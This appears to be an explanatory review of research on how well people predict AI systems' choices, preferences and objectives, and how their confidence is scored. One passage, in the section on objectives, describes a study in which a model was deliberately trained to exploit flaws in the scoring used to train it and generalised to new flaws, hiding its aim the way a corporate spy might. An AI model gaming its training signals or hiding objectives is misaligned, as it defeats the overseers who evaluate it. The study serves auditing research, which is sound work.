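# How accurately people predict an AI system's goals and preferences, and how well their confidence matches

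## What is predicted and how accuracy and confidence are scored

People who use, train or inspect an AI system act on beliefs about what it will do. A user who lets a chatbot pick an investment expects it to choose roughly as she would, and a developer who releases a model expects it to keep behaving as it did in testing. To find out how often such predictions are right, and whether people are as confident in them as they should be, researchers collect predictions, establish the right answers independently and compare the two. Most of this research concerns language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which companies train to continue text and usually train further to act as assistants.

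In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), 300 people in the United States played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a stranger for small sums of money. If both players cooperate, each earns 80 tokens, and if both defect, each earns 70. If only one cooperates, that player earns 60 and the other earns 90. Defecting therefore earns a player 10 more tokens whatever the other does, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Of the participants, 57% cooperated. The researchers then told them that an AI chatbot had faced the same choice thousands of times on behalf of a human user, and asked how often it had cooperated. The average guess was 51%, but OpenAI's model GPT-4o had cooperated 10% of the time.

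### Behaviour, preferences and objectives

That guess was about the chatbot's behaviour, meaning what a system outputs or does in a given situation. Here the situation was a single prompt with fixed wording.

A preference is a broader, stable pattern in which options a system chooses over others. He and colleagues also had GPT-4o divide tokens between its user and a stranger. It gave the stranger 49 tokens out of 100 and 143 out of 300. It gave 64 out of 100 when the stranger received two tokens for each one given, and 39 when the stranger received only half a token. Someone who predicted that GPT-4o splits money about evenly, and gives more when the recipient gets more for each unit given, would be predicting a preference and would expect the pattern to hold in untried games.

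An objective is broader still. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) say a model has an objective when its behaviour fits the pursuit of some aim across many kinds of situation, including some that its training never covered. By this standard, most chatbots have the objective of being helpful. Their definition does not require the model to represent the aim internally, and a model can have several objectives at once, even conflicting ones.

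A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each candidate, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. Researchers can therefore check a prediction about its behaviour by sampling it many times. For GPT-4o, He and colleagues instead read the probabilities directly. They recorded the 20 most likely first tokens of its answer, averaged the answers weighted by probability, and repeated this 100 times because the probabilities vary slightly. For the prisoner's dilemma, they used the probability of the token that stood for cooperating. Google's Gemini models did not provide these probabilities, so the researchers asked each question 1,000 times and averaged the answers. If a model makes a choice one time in ten, 1,000 queries estimate the rate to within about two percentage points, which is precise enough when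 the average guess is 41 points off.

This gives the correct answer for one model under one prompt. He and colleagues worded the prompt so that GPT-4o gave its choice without reasoning first, and a model that reasons first might choose differently. The participants saw the chatbot's instructions but did not know which chatbot it was, so some of their error could in principle come from having a different one in mind.

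Checking a preference requires the same sampling across a range of choices, plus a judgement about which choices belong together. The four giving games above seem to belong together, but the model's choices in a fifth could differ from the pattern. Someone would then have to decide whether the prediction was wrong or the fifth game didn't belong with the others. All this assumes that the model has stable preferences.

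Sampling a model's behaviour cannot establish its objective, because an objective also applies in untested situations, and two quite different objectives can produce identical behaviour in all the tested ones. Marks and colleagues compare the problem to a corporate spy who does her job well while working towards her own agenda, which watching her work would not reveal. Researchers therefore often plant an objective in training, so that they know the answer before anyone starts guessing. They still need to check that the model has acquired it, because training a model to behave in certain ways does not fix how it generalises. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that would exploit any flaw it believed to exist in the automated scoring used to train chatbots. They invented 52 flaws, taught the model about them, and rewarded it for exploiting 47. The model also exploited the other five, as well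 as new flaws that it read about only during the test. This is good evidence for a general objective, but a model built for the purpose may be easier or harder to read than one whose objectives nobody chose.

### Accuracy compared with what?

In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of his tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. He had been right 96.6% of the time. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who forecast "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Finley had forecast a tornado 100 times and been right 28 times, and he had missed 23 of the 51 tornadoes that occurred.

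Finley did have modest skill, which neither his 96.6% accuracy nor the criticism of it had shown. Gilbert calculated that 100 tornado warnings scattered at random would get 100 × 51 / 2,803 hits, or fewer than two. Finley had 28. Gilbert subtracted the hits expected by chance from both Finley's hits and the number of occasions on which a tornado was forecast or observed, then divided the first result by the second. Finley scored 0.22 on this scale, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

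If a model rarely deceives its users, the prediction that it won't deceive them on a given prompt will be right nearly every time, even when it comes from someone who knows nothing about the model. Accuracy therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, and three are common. The first is chance, which is 50% for a choice between two options and 25% for four. The second is the base rate, the score someone would get by always predicting the most common outcome. The third is specific to predictions about human-like systems, and is the score someone would get by assuming that the machine will do what a person would.

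The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of weather scientists under the World Meteorological Organization, uses the word "skill" for accuracy relative to such a reference. Where a perfect forecast has zero error, the formula is

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the prediction}}{\text{error of the baseline}}$$

A skill of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative value means worse than the baseline. For the prisoner's dilemma, the baseline is to predict that GPT-4o will do what a person would do. The baseline's error was 47 points (57 against 10) and the participants' error was 41. Their skill was therefore 0.13, which means they did only slightly better than if they had assumed GPT-4o would act like a person.

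He and colleagues score their data with a close relative of this formula, which they call relative prediction accuracy:

$$\text{RPA} = 1 - \frac{|P - Y|}{|P - Y| + |P - X|}$$

Here $P$ is the average prediction, $Y$ the chatbot's average choice and $X$ the average choice of the human participants. A value of 1 means that people predicted the chatbot's choice exactly, and 0 means that they predicted the human average. When the prediction lies between $X$ and $Y$, as in the prisoner's dilemma, RPA and skill are equal. When it lies outside that range, RPA overstates accuracy. In one gambling task, the participants wagered 32 tokens on average and guessed that the chatbot would wager 36, while GPT-4o wagered 12. Predicting that the chatbot would wager the same as the participants would have been off by 20 tokens, while the actual guess was off by 25. RPA is still 0.15, whereas the ordinary skill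 formula gives −0.22.

The human baseline is harder to beat when a chatbot chooses much as people do, because the baseline is then already nearly right. If the chatbot chooses very differently, anyone with real knowledge of it should beat the baseline easily, so failing to do so suggests that the predictor lacks that knowledge.

### Scoring confidence

All of the scores so far treat a guess and a firm conviction alike. To score confidence, the predictor has to attach a probability to each prediction. Write $c_i$ for the stated probability that prediction $i$ is right, and let $x_i$ be 1 if it proves right and 0 if it does not. Overconfidence over $n$ predictions is average confidence minus the share that prove right:

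$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the two:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - x_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

Suppose someone makes ten predictions about a chatbot, each at 90% confidence, and seven prove right. Her overconfidence is 20 percentage points. Each right prediction adds 0.1² = 0.01 to her total and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so her Brier score, where lower is better, is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. Saying 50% every time would also have scored 0.25, so her overconfidence cancelled the benefit of being right more often than chance. If she had said 70% every time, she would have scored 0.21.

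She would also have been calibrated if she had said 70% each time, because calibration means that stated confidence matches the share of predictions that are right. But a flat 70% doesn't help anyone decide which of the ten predictions to rely on. That requires discrimination, which means being more confident when right than when wrong. (Psychologists often call it resolution or relative accuracy.) A common measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means that every right prediction had higher confidence than every wrong one.

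The table gives five ways of attaching confidence to the same ten predictions, seven of them right.

| Confidence stated | Overconfidence | Brier score | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | +20 points | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 50% on all ten | −20 points | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% on all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 100% on four (all right), 50% on six (three right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 95% on the seven right, 85% on the three wrong | +22 points | 0.22 | 1.0 |

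The predictor in the last row always gives lower confidence to the predictions that fail, but she scores worse than someone who says 70% every time because her lower confidence is still 85%. Once readers notice that her 85% predictions fail, they can treat that number as a sign that a prediction is wrong. They can't pick out the failures of the person who says 90% every time, because all of that person's predictions have the same confidence.

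The Brier score reflects both qualities. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that it equals a penalty for miscalibration, plus the uncertainty in the outcomes, minus a deduction for sorting the predictions into groups with different outcome rates. In the first row, the penalty is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, the uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the deduction is zero, so the score is 0.25.

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the Brier score for weather forecasts. Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained on three occasions. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would score 0.42 (0.21 on the modern scale), the best possible result for a constant forecast. The actual forecaster, who varied his probabilities, scored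 0.19 (just under 0.10 on the modern scale).

Brier wanted a score that a forecaster could not improve by writing down something he did not believe. If an event has probability $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, his expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. Bluffing costs points on average, and so does false modesty. Rewards for accuracy alone lack this property. He and colleagues, for instance, paid a bonus for any guess within 10% of the chatbot's average, so a hunch and a certainty earned the same.

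Average overconfidence near zero can also hide large individual errors. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, asked 502 people to predict American football games and then to estimate how many of their predictions would come true. On average, they predicted 60.6% of the games correctly and estimated 58.7%, so as a group they were only slightly underconfident. But individual estimates differed from actual results by an average of nearly 16 points, because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out in the group average.

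Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out across levels of confidence, as when somebody is too sure at 90% and not sure enough at 60%. Expected calibration error prevents this by using the absolute gap at each level. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) computes it by sorting answers into bins by stated confidence, taking the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps with more weight on bins that hold more answers. The flat 70% predictor also has an expected calibration error of zero, so a separate measure of discrimination is still needed.

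Ten predictions are very few for judging whether someone's confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who is right 90% of the time when they say they are 90% confident will still get seven or fewer right out of ten about 7% of the time, but will almost never get 70 or fewer right out of 100.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three things psychologists have called "overconfidence". Overestimation is overrating one's own performance, as when a student believes she got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is overrating oneself relative to other people, as when she thinks she came top but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers usually detect it by asking people for a range, such as one they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile. In such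 studies, people's 90% ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

Each kind of overconfidence can occur in predictions about AI. A safety researcher might overestimate how many of her forecasts about a model came true without thinking she forecasts better than her colleagues. A participant who was 90% sure that GPT-4o cooperates between 40% and 60% of the time would have been overprecise, whatever he thought of his own record.

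Asking for confidence item by item, as in the ten-prediction example, does not separate overestimation from overprecision. When an item has two possible answers, being too sure of one's choice counts as both. Moore and Healy found that roughly three quarters of the studies of overestimation had this problem. Asking people afterwards how many items they think they got right reduces the overlap.

As a task gets harder, overestimation tends to increase and overplacement tends to decrease. Suppose a woman expects to get five out of ten questions right on a quiz, but it is hard, and she and everyone else get two. Her impression of how she did is unreliable, so she guesses a score between that impression and her expectation, say three. She knows even less about how the others did, so her guess for them stays closer to her expectation, at four. She has overestimated her own score and also wrongly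 ranked herself below the others. On an easy quiz, both errors reverse. Moore and Healy derive this pattern from ordinary Bayesian updating, without assuming that people are vain.

Measured overconfidence depends partly on how hard the questions are. If specialists predicting an unfamiliar new model are more overconfident than lay users predicting a familiar one, that alone does not show that the specialists are worse at judging their own knowledge.

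### The predictor's confidence and the model's

A model's confidence in its own answer needs to be scored separately from a person's confidence that the answer is correct. For example, a chatbot's answer to a chemistry question may come with a stated confidence of 95%, while a user who reads it thinks the answer is 80% likely to be correct.

Michael and colleagues studied the confidence stated by eleven models from the 2024 and 2025 generations. On average, the models gave their favoured answers 88% confidence and were correct on 79% of questions, so they were 9 points overconfident. The gap between confidence and accuracy depended strongly on difficulty, as it does with people. In one test, the models were given a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. They guessed the age at which the person would die and stated the probability that the guess would be within a certain number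 of years of the actual age at death. The true probability came from American life tables. When the margin was a single year, the models stated 34% on average, but the true figure was about 10%. When the margin was wide, they tended to be underconfident.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. People read the model's standard explanations and judged how likely its answers were to be correct. Their calibration error was much larger than the model's, and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they trusted the answers too much. The model's confidence was measured from the probabilities it assigned to its tokens, not from a percentage stated in words. Such probabilities can estimate a model's reliability fairly well, but Cash and colleagues doubt that a typical user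 would know how to find or interpret them.

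## Predicting a chatbot's choices about money, risk and fairness

The prisoner's dilemma was one of nine tasks that He and colleagues set their 300 participants in January 2025. In the other eight, people bet tokens, put a price on waiting for money, gave tokens away or tried to outguess everyone else. Most of these tasks have no single right answer for everyone. How much to bet, for example, depends on how much a person minds losing. Participants therefore couldn't predict the chatbot's choice just by working out the correct one.

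Participants first made their own choices for real money (1,000 tokens were worth a dollar), without feedback. They then read the chatbot's instructions, which described it as a helpful assistant answering for a busy user. Finally, they predicted its average choice in each of the nine tasks and in a tenth they had not faced themselves. They earned ten cents for each prediction within 10% of GPT-4o's average.

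*Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025), a preregistration written before data collection, stated two hypotheses. The first was that the average prediction would be closer to people's actual choices than to the chatbot's. The researchers later called this anthropomorphic projection: predicting that an AI system will choose more like the average person than it does. The second was that each person's predictions would follow that person's own choices, which they called self-projection. Both hypotheses held in all nine tasks.

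### How close the average prediction came

| Task | People chose | People predicted | GPT-4o chose | RPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens (35% chance to triple the bet) | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 |
| Bet from 200 tokens (50% chance of 2.5 times the bet) | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.16 |
| Tokens in 60 days worth as much as 150 in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.15 |
| Gift from 100 tokens | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 |
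| Gift from 300 tokens | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 | 0.16 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, doubled for the recipient | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.11 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, halved for the recipient | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 0.17 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57.3 | 51.2 | 10.1 | 0.13 |
| Number from 0 to 100, aiming at two thirds of the average | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 |

The last column is relative prediction accuracy, which runs from 0 (the human average) to 1 (the chatbot's choice). For the gift from 100 tokens (economists call this the dictator game, because the recipient has no say), it comes to

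$$\text{RPA} = 1 - \frac{|31.68 - 48.94|}{|31.68 - 48.94| + |31.68 - 27.27|} = 1 - \frac{17.26}{21.67} = 0.20$$

At best, people's predictions moved a fifth of the way from the human average to GPT-4o's choice. The smallest shift was 0.08 of the way, in the guessing game. The 95% confidence interval stayed below 0.5, the halfway mark, in every task.

In eight of the nine tasks, the average prediction differed from the human average in the same direction as GPT-4o's choices. Participants expected GPT-4o to be more generous and more patient than they were and to cooperate less, but they badly underestimated the size of these differences. Some predictions barely differed from the human average. The two-point difference in the guessing game could easily be sampling noise, and RPA does not show this because it cannot fall below 0.

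The exception was the 35% bet, where people expected the chatbot to bet more than they did, but it bet much less. A token staked on that bet returns 1.05 tokens on average, so the bet is barely worth making, while a token staked on the 50% bet returns 1.25. GPT-4o staked 12% of its tokens on the 35% bet and 62% on the 50% bet. People staked 32% and 46%, and predicted that the chatbot would stake 36% and 48%. They expected it to respond to the odds about as weakly as they did.

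People might have predicted GPT-4o's gifts more accurately by asking what is considered decent. GPT-4o split 100 tokens almost equally, while the people predicting its choice expected something close to what people do themselves. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, describe an equal split as the social norm in this game, even though most people keep more for themselves. Across two experiments, they asked 2,658 British and American participants how appropriate various decisions were, and paid them for matching the most common rating. Participants rated splits made by a language model on someone's behalf as less appropriate than the same splits made by a person, but the most common rating did not change. These findings suggest that GPT-4o did roughly what people approve of.

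Individual predictions also varied widely around the averages. Predictions for the gift from 100 tokens had a mean of 32 tokens and a standard deviation of 26. He and colleagues put all the tasks on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that individual predictions missed GPT-4o's choice by roughly 30 points on average. About 11% of participants copied text from the page at least once, possibly to ask a language model for help, and their errors were about 15% smaller. Without these participants, RPA ranges from 0.05 to 0.17, which is probably a fairer estimate of how well people predict unaided.

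The participants gave no confidence ratings, so nobody can tell from these data whether they knew how little they knew.

### One's own choice as a guide to the chatbot's

Everyone in the experiment was predicting the same chatbot, so the right answer was the same for a generous participant as for a stingy one. If predictions were accurate, a person's own choice would say nothing about their prediction. To test this, He and colleagues fitted a line for each task:

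$$P_i = \alpha + \rho\,(X_i - \bar{X}) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $P_i$ is person $i$'s prediction, $X_i$ is that person's own choice and $\bar{X}$ is the average choice. The slope $\rho$ measures self-projection, with 0 meaning none. If $\rho$ is 1, somebody who gives ten tokens more than average also predicts ten tokens more than somebody who gives the average amount.

The slope was between 0.35 and 0.49 in the eight tasks with numerical answers. It was 0.15 in the prisoner's dilemma, where people can only cooperate or defect. That slope implies that cooperators expected the chatbot to cooperate about 58% of the time and defectors about 43%. Both estimates were far above the chatbot's actual rate of 10%.

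These slopes are probably too low, because a single choice is a noisy measure of someone's taste for risk or generosity, and such noise pulls the slope toward zero. When the researchers corrected for it using the person's choices in related tasks, the slopes for betting and giving rose to between 0.41 and 0.55.

Participants' predictions might have resembled their own choices only because they always chose first, then remembered a number and typed it again or adjusted it a little. In the tenth task, which was meant to test this, they predicted how much the chatbot would give away out of 200 tokens, a choice they had never made themselves. Participants who had given ten more tokens out of 100 predicted that the chatbot would give about 8.5 more out of 200. Gifts in each of the other giving tasks explained between 10% and 18% of the variation in these predictions, whereas bets explained less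 than 4%. The predictions therefore mainly reflected participants' generosity rather than a general habit of typing large numbers.

This is decent evidence that participants weren't repeating a number they remembered. It is weaker evidence that they weren't reusing a remembered proportion, because someone who recalls giving away a third can predict a third of any sum. Asking half the participants to make their predictions before their own choices would have tested this more cleanly.

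Self-projection and anthropomorphic projection are separate errors. If people project only their own departures from the average, generous people guess too high and stingy people guess too low, but these errors cancel out, so the average prediction could still have been right about GPT-4o. People could also have shown anthropomorphic projection without any self-projection, if everybody had predicted the human average exactly.

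One might suspect a single cause behind both: people blend their own choice with what they correctly know about the chatbot. If they gave their own choice a weight of 0.4, the truth would get 0.6, and $\rho$ and RPA would add up to 1. In fact the two added up to between 0.28 and 0.60, and the confidence intervals excluded 1 in every task. The participants must have leaned on something else as well, and the natural candidate is their idea of what people in general would choose. (Using one's own choice as evidence need not be irrational for someone who knows little else about the system.)

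### Experience with AI did not help

In a study by He and colleagues, frequent users of generative AI predicted chatbots no better than other participants. The average error of people who used it on at least two days in a typical week differed from that of people who used it less by about a tenth of a point on the 100-point scale. Paying subscribers did about three points worse than others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

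Self-projection hardly varied with experience either. The slope was 0.06 lower among the frequent users, a difference that was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with a reduction of up to 0.16, but even that would leave most of the projection in place, since the typical slope was about 0.4. Participants who had ever used a text chatbot projected slightly more than those who had not.

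This may be because ordinary use doesn't show people how a chatbot makes such choices. Somebody who uses one to draft emails never finds out how it would divide 100 tokens with a stranger. People also misjudge chatbots on factual questions, as Vafa and colleagues found in 2024, but users sometimes discover that a factual answer was wrong.

Participants who agreed that AI decisions resemble human ones made errors about 8% smaller. This is surprising, because participants overall expected the chatbot to behave more like a human than it did. But those who agreed also predicted larger gifts, by about 21 tokens out of 300, which brought their predictions closer to GPT-4o's choices. Evidently, people who agree with a survey statement that AI and human decisions are similar don't necessarily predict that an AI will do what the average person would.

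### Are people easier to predict?

In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted the average choices of other people. They projected their own choices onto other people about as strongly as the earlier participants had onto the chatbot. The slopes for people ranged from 0.22 to 0.59, and averaged over the tasks, the slope for the chatbot was 0.87 times the slope for people.

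However, the average predictions were far more accurate. Participants predicted a cooperation rate of 56%, and the actual rate was 55%. They predicted a gift of 24 tokens out of 100, and people gave 20 on average. They also predicted a bet of 84 tokens out of 200, and the actual average was 85.

People may understand other people but not chatbots, but these averages would look much the same if they understood neither. Suppose every participant predicted that everyone else would choose exactly as she did. Her guess might be far off, yet the average guess would equal the average choice, because both would be calculated from the same set of numbers. If participants also predicted that GPT-4o would choose as they did, their average guess would again be the human average, which is the wrong answer for GPT-4o.

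People's own choices explained 21% to 43% of the variation in their predictions of other people, but only 8% to 25% of the variation in their predictions of the chatbot. A larger share of the variation in predictions about the chatbot therefore came from other sources, which fits the view that people found it harder to picture. The second group was on average seven years older and gave away less, and the researchers did not randomly assign participants to the two experiments, so small differences between the experiments' results mean little.

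### How a better system can leave its user worse off

He and colleagues use a mathematical model of delegation to work out what a user loses when she is wrong about a chatbot. In the model, she decides whether to let an AI system choose for her. One of their examples is a charitable donation.

Suppose the right donation depends on how effective the charity is, which the user doesn't know. She has three options:

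- She can give her usual amount, which will typically be wrong by $10.
- She can study the charity's accounts and find the right amount, at a cost in time and effort.
- She can delegate to a system that knows the charity well but always gives too much by a fixed sum.

In the model, the loss from a wrong donation is the square of the error, so her average loss is 100 if she gives the usual amount. The effort of studying the accounts is measured in the same units. The next case assumes that she perceives only a fifth of the system's bias, the best figure from the experiment.

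1. The system gives $55 too much. She expects it to give $11 too much, which is slightly worse than the $10 error of her usual amount, so she never delegates.
2. The developers improve the system, and it now gives $45 too much. She expects an error of $9, a loss of 81. She therefore delegates whenever studying the accounts would cost her more than 81.
3. When she delegates, the real error is $45 and the loss is 2,025. With the old system she would have lost at most 100.

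A user who saw the bias accurately would have delegated to neither version, so the improvement would have made no difference to her. Someone who always delegated would have gained from it. The harm arises because a user who underestimates the bias starts delegating once it falls below a certain point ($50 in this example), when the system begins to look good enough to her. If the developers reduced the bias below $10, delegating would do better than choosing the usual amount, but she would still delegate in some cases where studying the accounts was worth the trouble.

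Self-projection can leave a user with more unusual tastes better off than one whose tastes are closer to the average. Suppose a system has no bias and always gives the right amount for the average donor. One user likes to give $16 more than that. With a slope of 0.4, she thinks the system shares 40% of her difference from the average, so she expects an error of $9.60 and sometimes delegates. The real error is $16. A second user likes to give $18 more than the average donor. She expects an error of $10.80, recognizes that the system does not suit her and never delegates. When she gives her usual amount, she is off by only $10.

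These conclusions are deduced from the model, since no participant in the experiment delegated anything. The model also leaves out learning. A real donor would presumably notice the $45 on her receipts, though it is unclear how quickly she would adjust. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment with grammar, travel and image-question tasks in which people revised their beliefs about an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. People also handed decisions over more readily the more accurate they thought the AI was, which supports the model's assumption that beliefs drive delegation.

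In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had participants judge how well an AI agent would reproduce their own taste for risk. This is closer to the donor's problem than judging whether an AI would be correct. Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose on their behalf. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the person's choices and another the instructions, and had both predict the person's choices in 13 new pairs. The copy given the choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy given the instructions was right 71% of the time.

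Participants also decided which of the two agents should act for them, and the share who picked the better one was statistically indistinguishable from chance. Most chose the agent they believed to be better, but their beliefs were often wrong. This is perhaps understandable, since the gap between the agents was three percentage points, or less than half a question out of 13. It is harder to excuse that participants thought the gap was substantially larger and acted on it, when for many of them there was barely any difference. Ellis and Huang found similar results when they repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4.

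### Which chatbot?

Participants in the 2025 experiment did not know which chatbot they were predicting, and this matters because chatbots' choices differ widely. He and colleagues also gave the tasks to three other models of the time. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, cooperated 93% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, while Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated 50% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave away 89 out of 100 tokens, and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave away none.

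The same predictions sometimes score very well against the three extra models. RPA is 0.94 for the gift from 100 tokens with GPT-4o-mini as the target, and 0.88 for the prisoner's dilemma with Gemini 1.5 Flash. It is above 0.5 in 5 of the 27 comparisons with these models. The high scores look like luck, because guesses that were close for a model in one task were usually far off for the same model in the next.

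Still, people who don't know which chatbot they are predicting should guess somewhere in the middle. The four models cooperated 38% of the time on average, so the participants' prediction of 51% was off by 13 points, compared with 41 points for GPT-4o alone. Part of what the main analysis counts as anthropomorphic projection may therefore be reasonable uncertainty about which chatbot they were predicting.

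This defence fails in two tasks, the guessing game and the one about waiting for tokens. In the guessing game, all four models chose numbers between 22 and 34, while people chose 51 and predicted that the models would choose 49. When stating how much they would need to wait an extra month for 150 tokens, the models gave amounts between 150 and 224, while people gave 300 and predicted 282 for the models. In both tasks, the models' answers were much closer to each other than to people's, which participants did not predict. I think these tasks are the experiment's best evidence for anthropomorphic projection, although they get less attention than the prisoner's dilemma.

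Differences between models extend beyond these four. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared models from the GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families and found that their preferences differed in every game. But GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen all gave away more than people do in the dictator game.

He and colleagues tested only models from 2024, which answered without reasoning first, and they accept that future models may come closer to what people expect. They expect self-projection to last longer. It can be measured whatever the model chooses, because people with different tastes are all predicting the same answer. Personalised systems complicate this, because a chatbot that has learned its user's tastes should choose differently for different users. Self-projection would then be limited to the tastes the system has not learned.

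### Playing against a language model

When people play a game against a chatbot, their choices can reveal what they expect it to do. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-person guessing game, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The player whose guess was closest to two thirds of the group's average guess won £3.

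A player who expects the others to choose 50 should choose a lower number, and lower still if she expects them to reason the same way. If everyone continues this reasoning, they all choose 0. The students chose 29 on average against each other and 23 against the language models, and the share who chose 0 rose from 4% to 15%. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said a language model could reason its way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize, which is surprising because cooperation gains the group nothing in this game.

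Both models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, chose 50 and gave muddled explanations for the number. The students had expected them to be more sophisticated than people, but they were less so. In the American experiment, participants made the opposite error. They expected the chatbot to choose 49, about as people do, but GPT-4o chose 24. So people do not always imagine a language model as an average person. The students, who came from mostly quantitative courses and were told that they were facing two "advanced" language models, seem to have imagined something closer to a calculating machine.

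There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, the students always played against people before playing against the models, so some of the drop from 29 to 23 may come from having more time to think about the game. When the researchers left out the one session that began with the human version, the difference shrank to about four points and was no longer statistically significant. Second, when both opponents choose 50, any lower number wins, including 0, so a student who had badly misjudged the models collected the same £3 as one who had predicted them perfectly.

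People also seem to distinguish between kinds of machine. In interviews reported in *When Trust Collides* (2025), players of a prisoner's dilemma described rule-based programs as predictable, but said they tried to use their own behaviour to gradually guide an opponent labelled as a language model. In the early rounds, they also cooperated more with the supposed language model than with the supposed rule-based program.

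That approach may work with newer models. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play many-round prisoner's dilemmas, mostly against GPT-5.2. The model cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of games and rarely defected first. Anyone who expected it to defect because GPT-4o had cooperated only 10% of the time would have been badly wrong. But the two figures don't show that the newer model is nicer, because GPT-4o played a single round, where defecting can't lead to retaliation.

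Participants who could not talk to GPT-5.2 cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single exchange of messages before the game raised this to 84%. When participants could chat before every round, they cooperated slightly more with the model than with another person, and they appeared to police it less. The most common strategy against a human was tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, while against GPT-5.2 it was to always cooperate. Anwar and Georgalos warn that cooperation broke down in so few games that these strategies are hard to tell apart.

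The 49% does not necessarily mean that players expected the machine to defect, because defecting brings the highest payoff when the partner cooperates. In one-shot games without communication, Karpus and colleagues (2021) found that people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Inferring players' expectations from their moves therefore requires knowing what they want, which is easier in the guessing game because the students wrote down their reasons.

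## Predicting which questions a model will answer correctly

Researchers can use an answer key to check whether a chatbot answers a geography question correctly. Finding out how it divides money is harder, because it takes repeated sampling and some judgement about which of its choices belong together. When people predict whether a model will answer correctly, researchers also tend to collect the predictions as probabilities, so they can score people's confidence as well as their accuracy.

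Predictions about which questions a model will answer correctly concern its abilities, not its goals. Someone could know exactly which chemistry questions a model gets right without knowing whether it would help a user make a poison. But people rely on beliefs about a model's abilities whenever they decide which tasks to give it, and they seem to form these beliefs partly by treating the model as a person.

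### What one answer suggests about the next

Someone who sees a chatbot solve a university physics problem will probably expect it to do simple arithmetic, but may conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese novels. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this pattern of inference the human generalization function. It takes a model's answer to one question and gives a person's revised belief that the model will answer another question correctly.

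In the survey, respondents read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Each respondent did this for 15 pairs of questions, and the researchers never named the model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, which cover school and university subjects, law, business and reasoning puzzles.

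In a pilot with random pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one question mostly did not change people's predictions about the other. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs where it would, and used it to select most of the later pairs. As a result, the 18,972 judgements they collected overrepresent cases in which people generalize from one question to another.

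People's generalizations were fairly regular. BERT distinguished question pairs that changed people's beliefs from those that did not with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a formula that used only whether the first answer was correct. BERT also predicted that people would change their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

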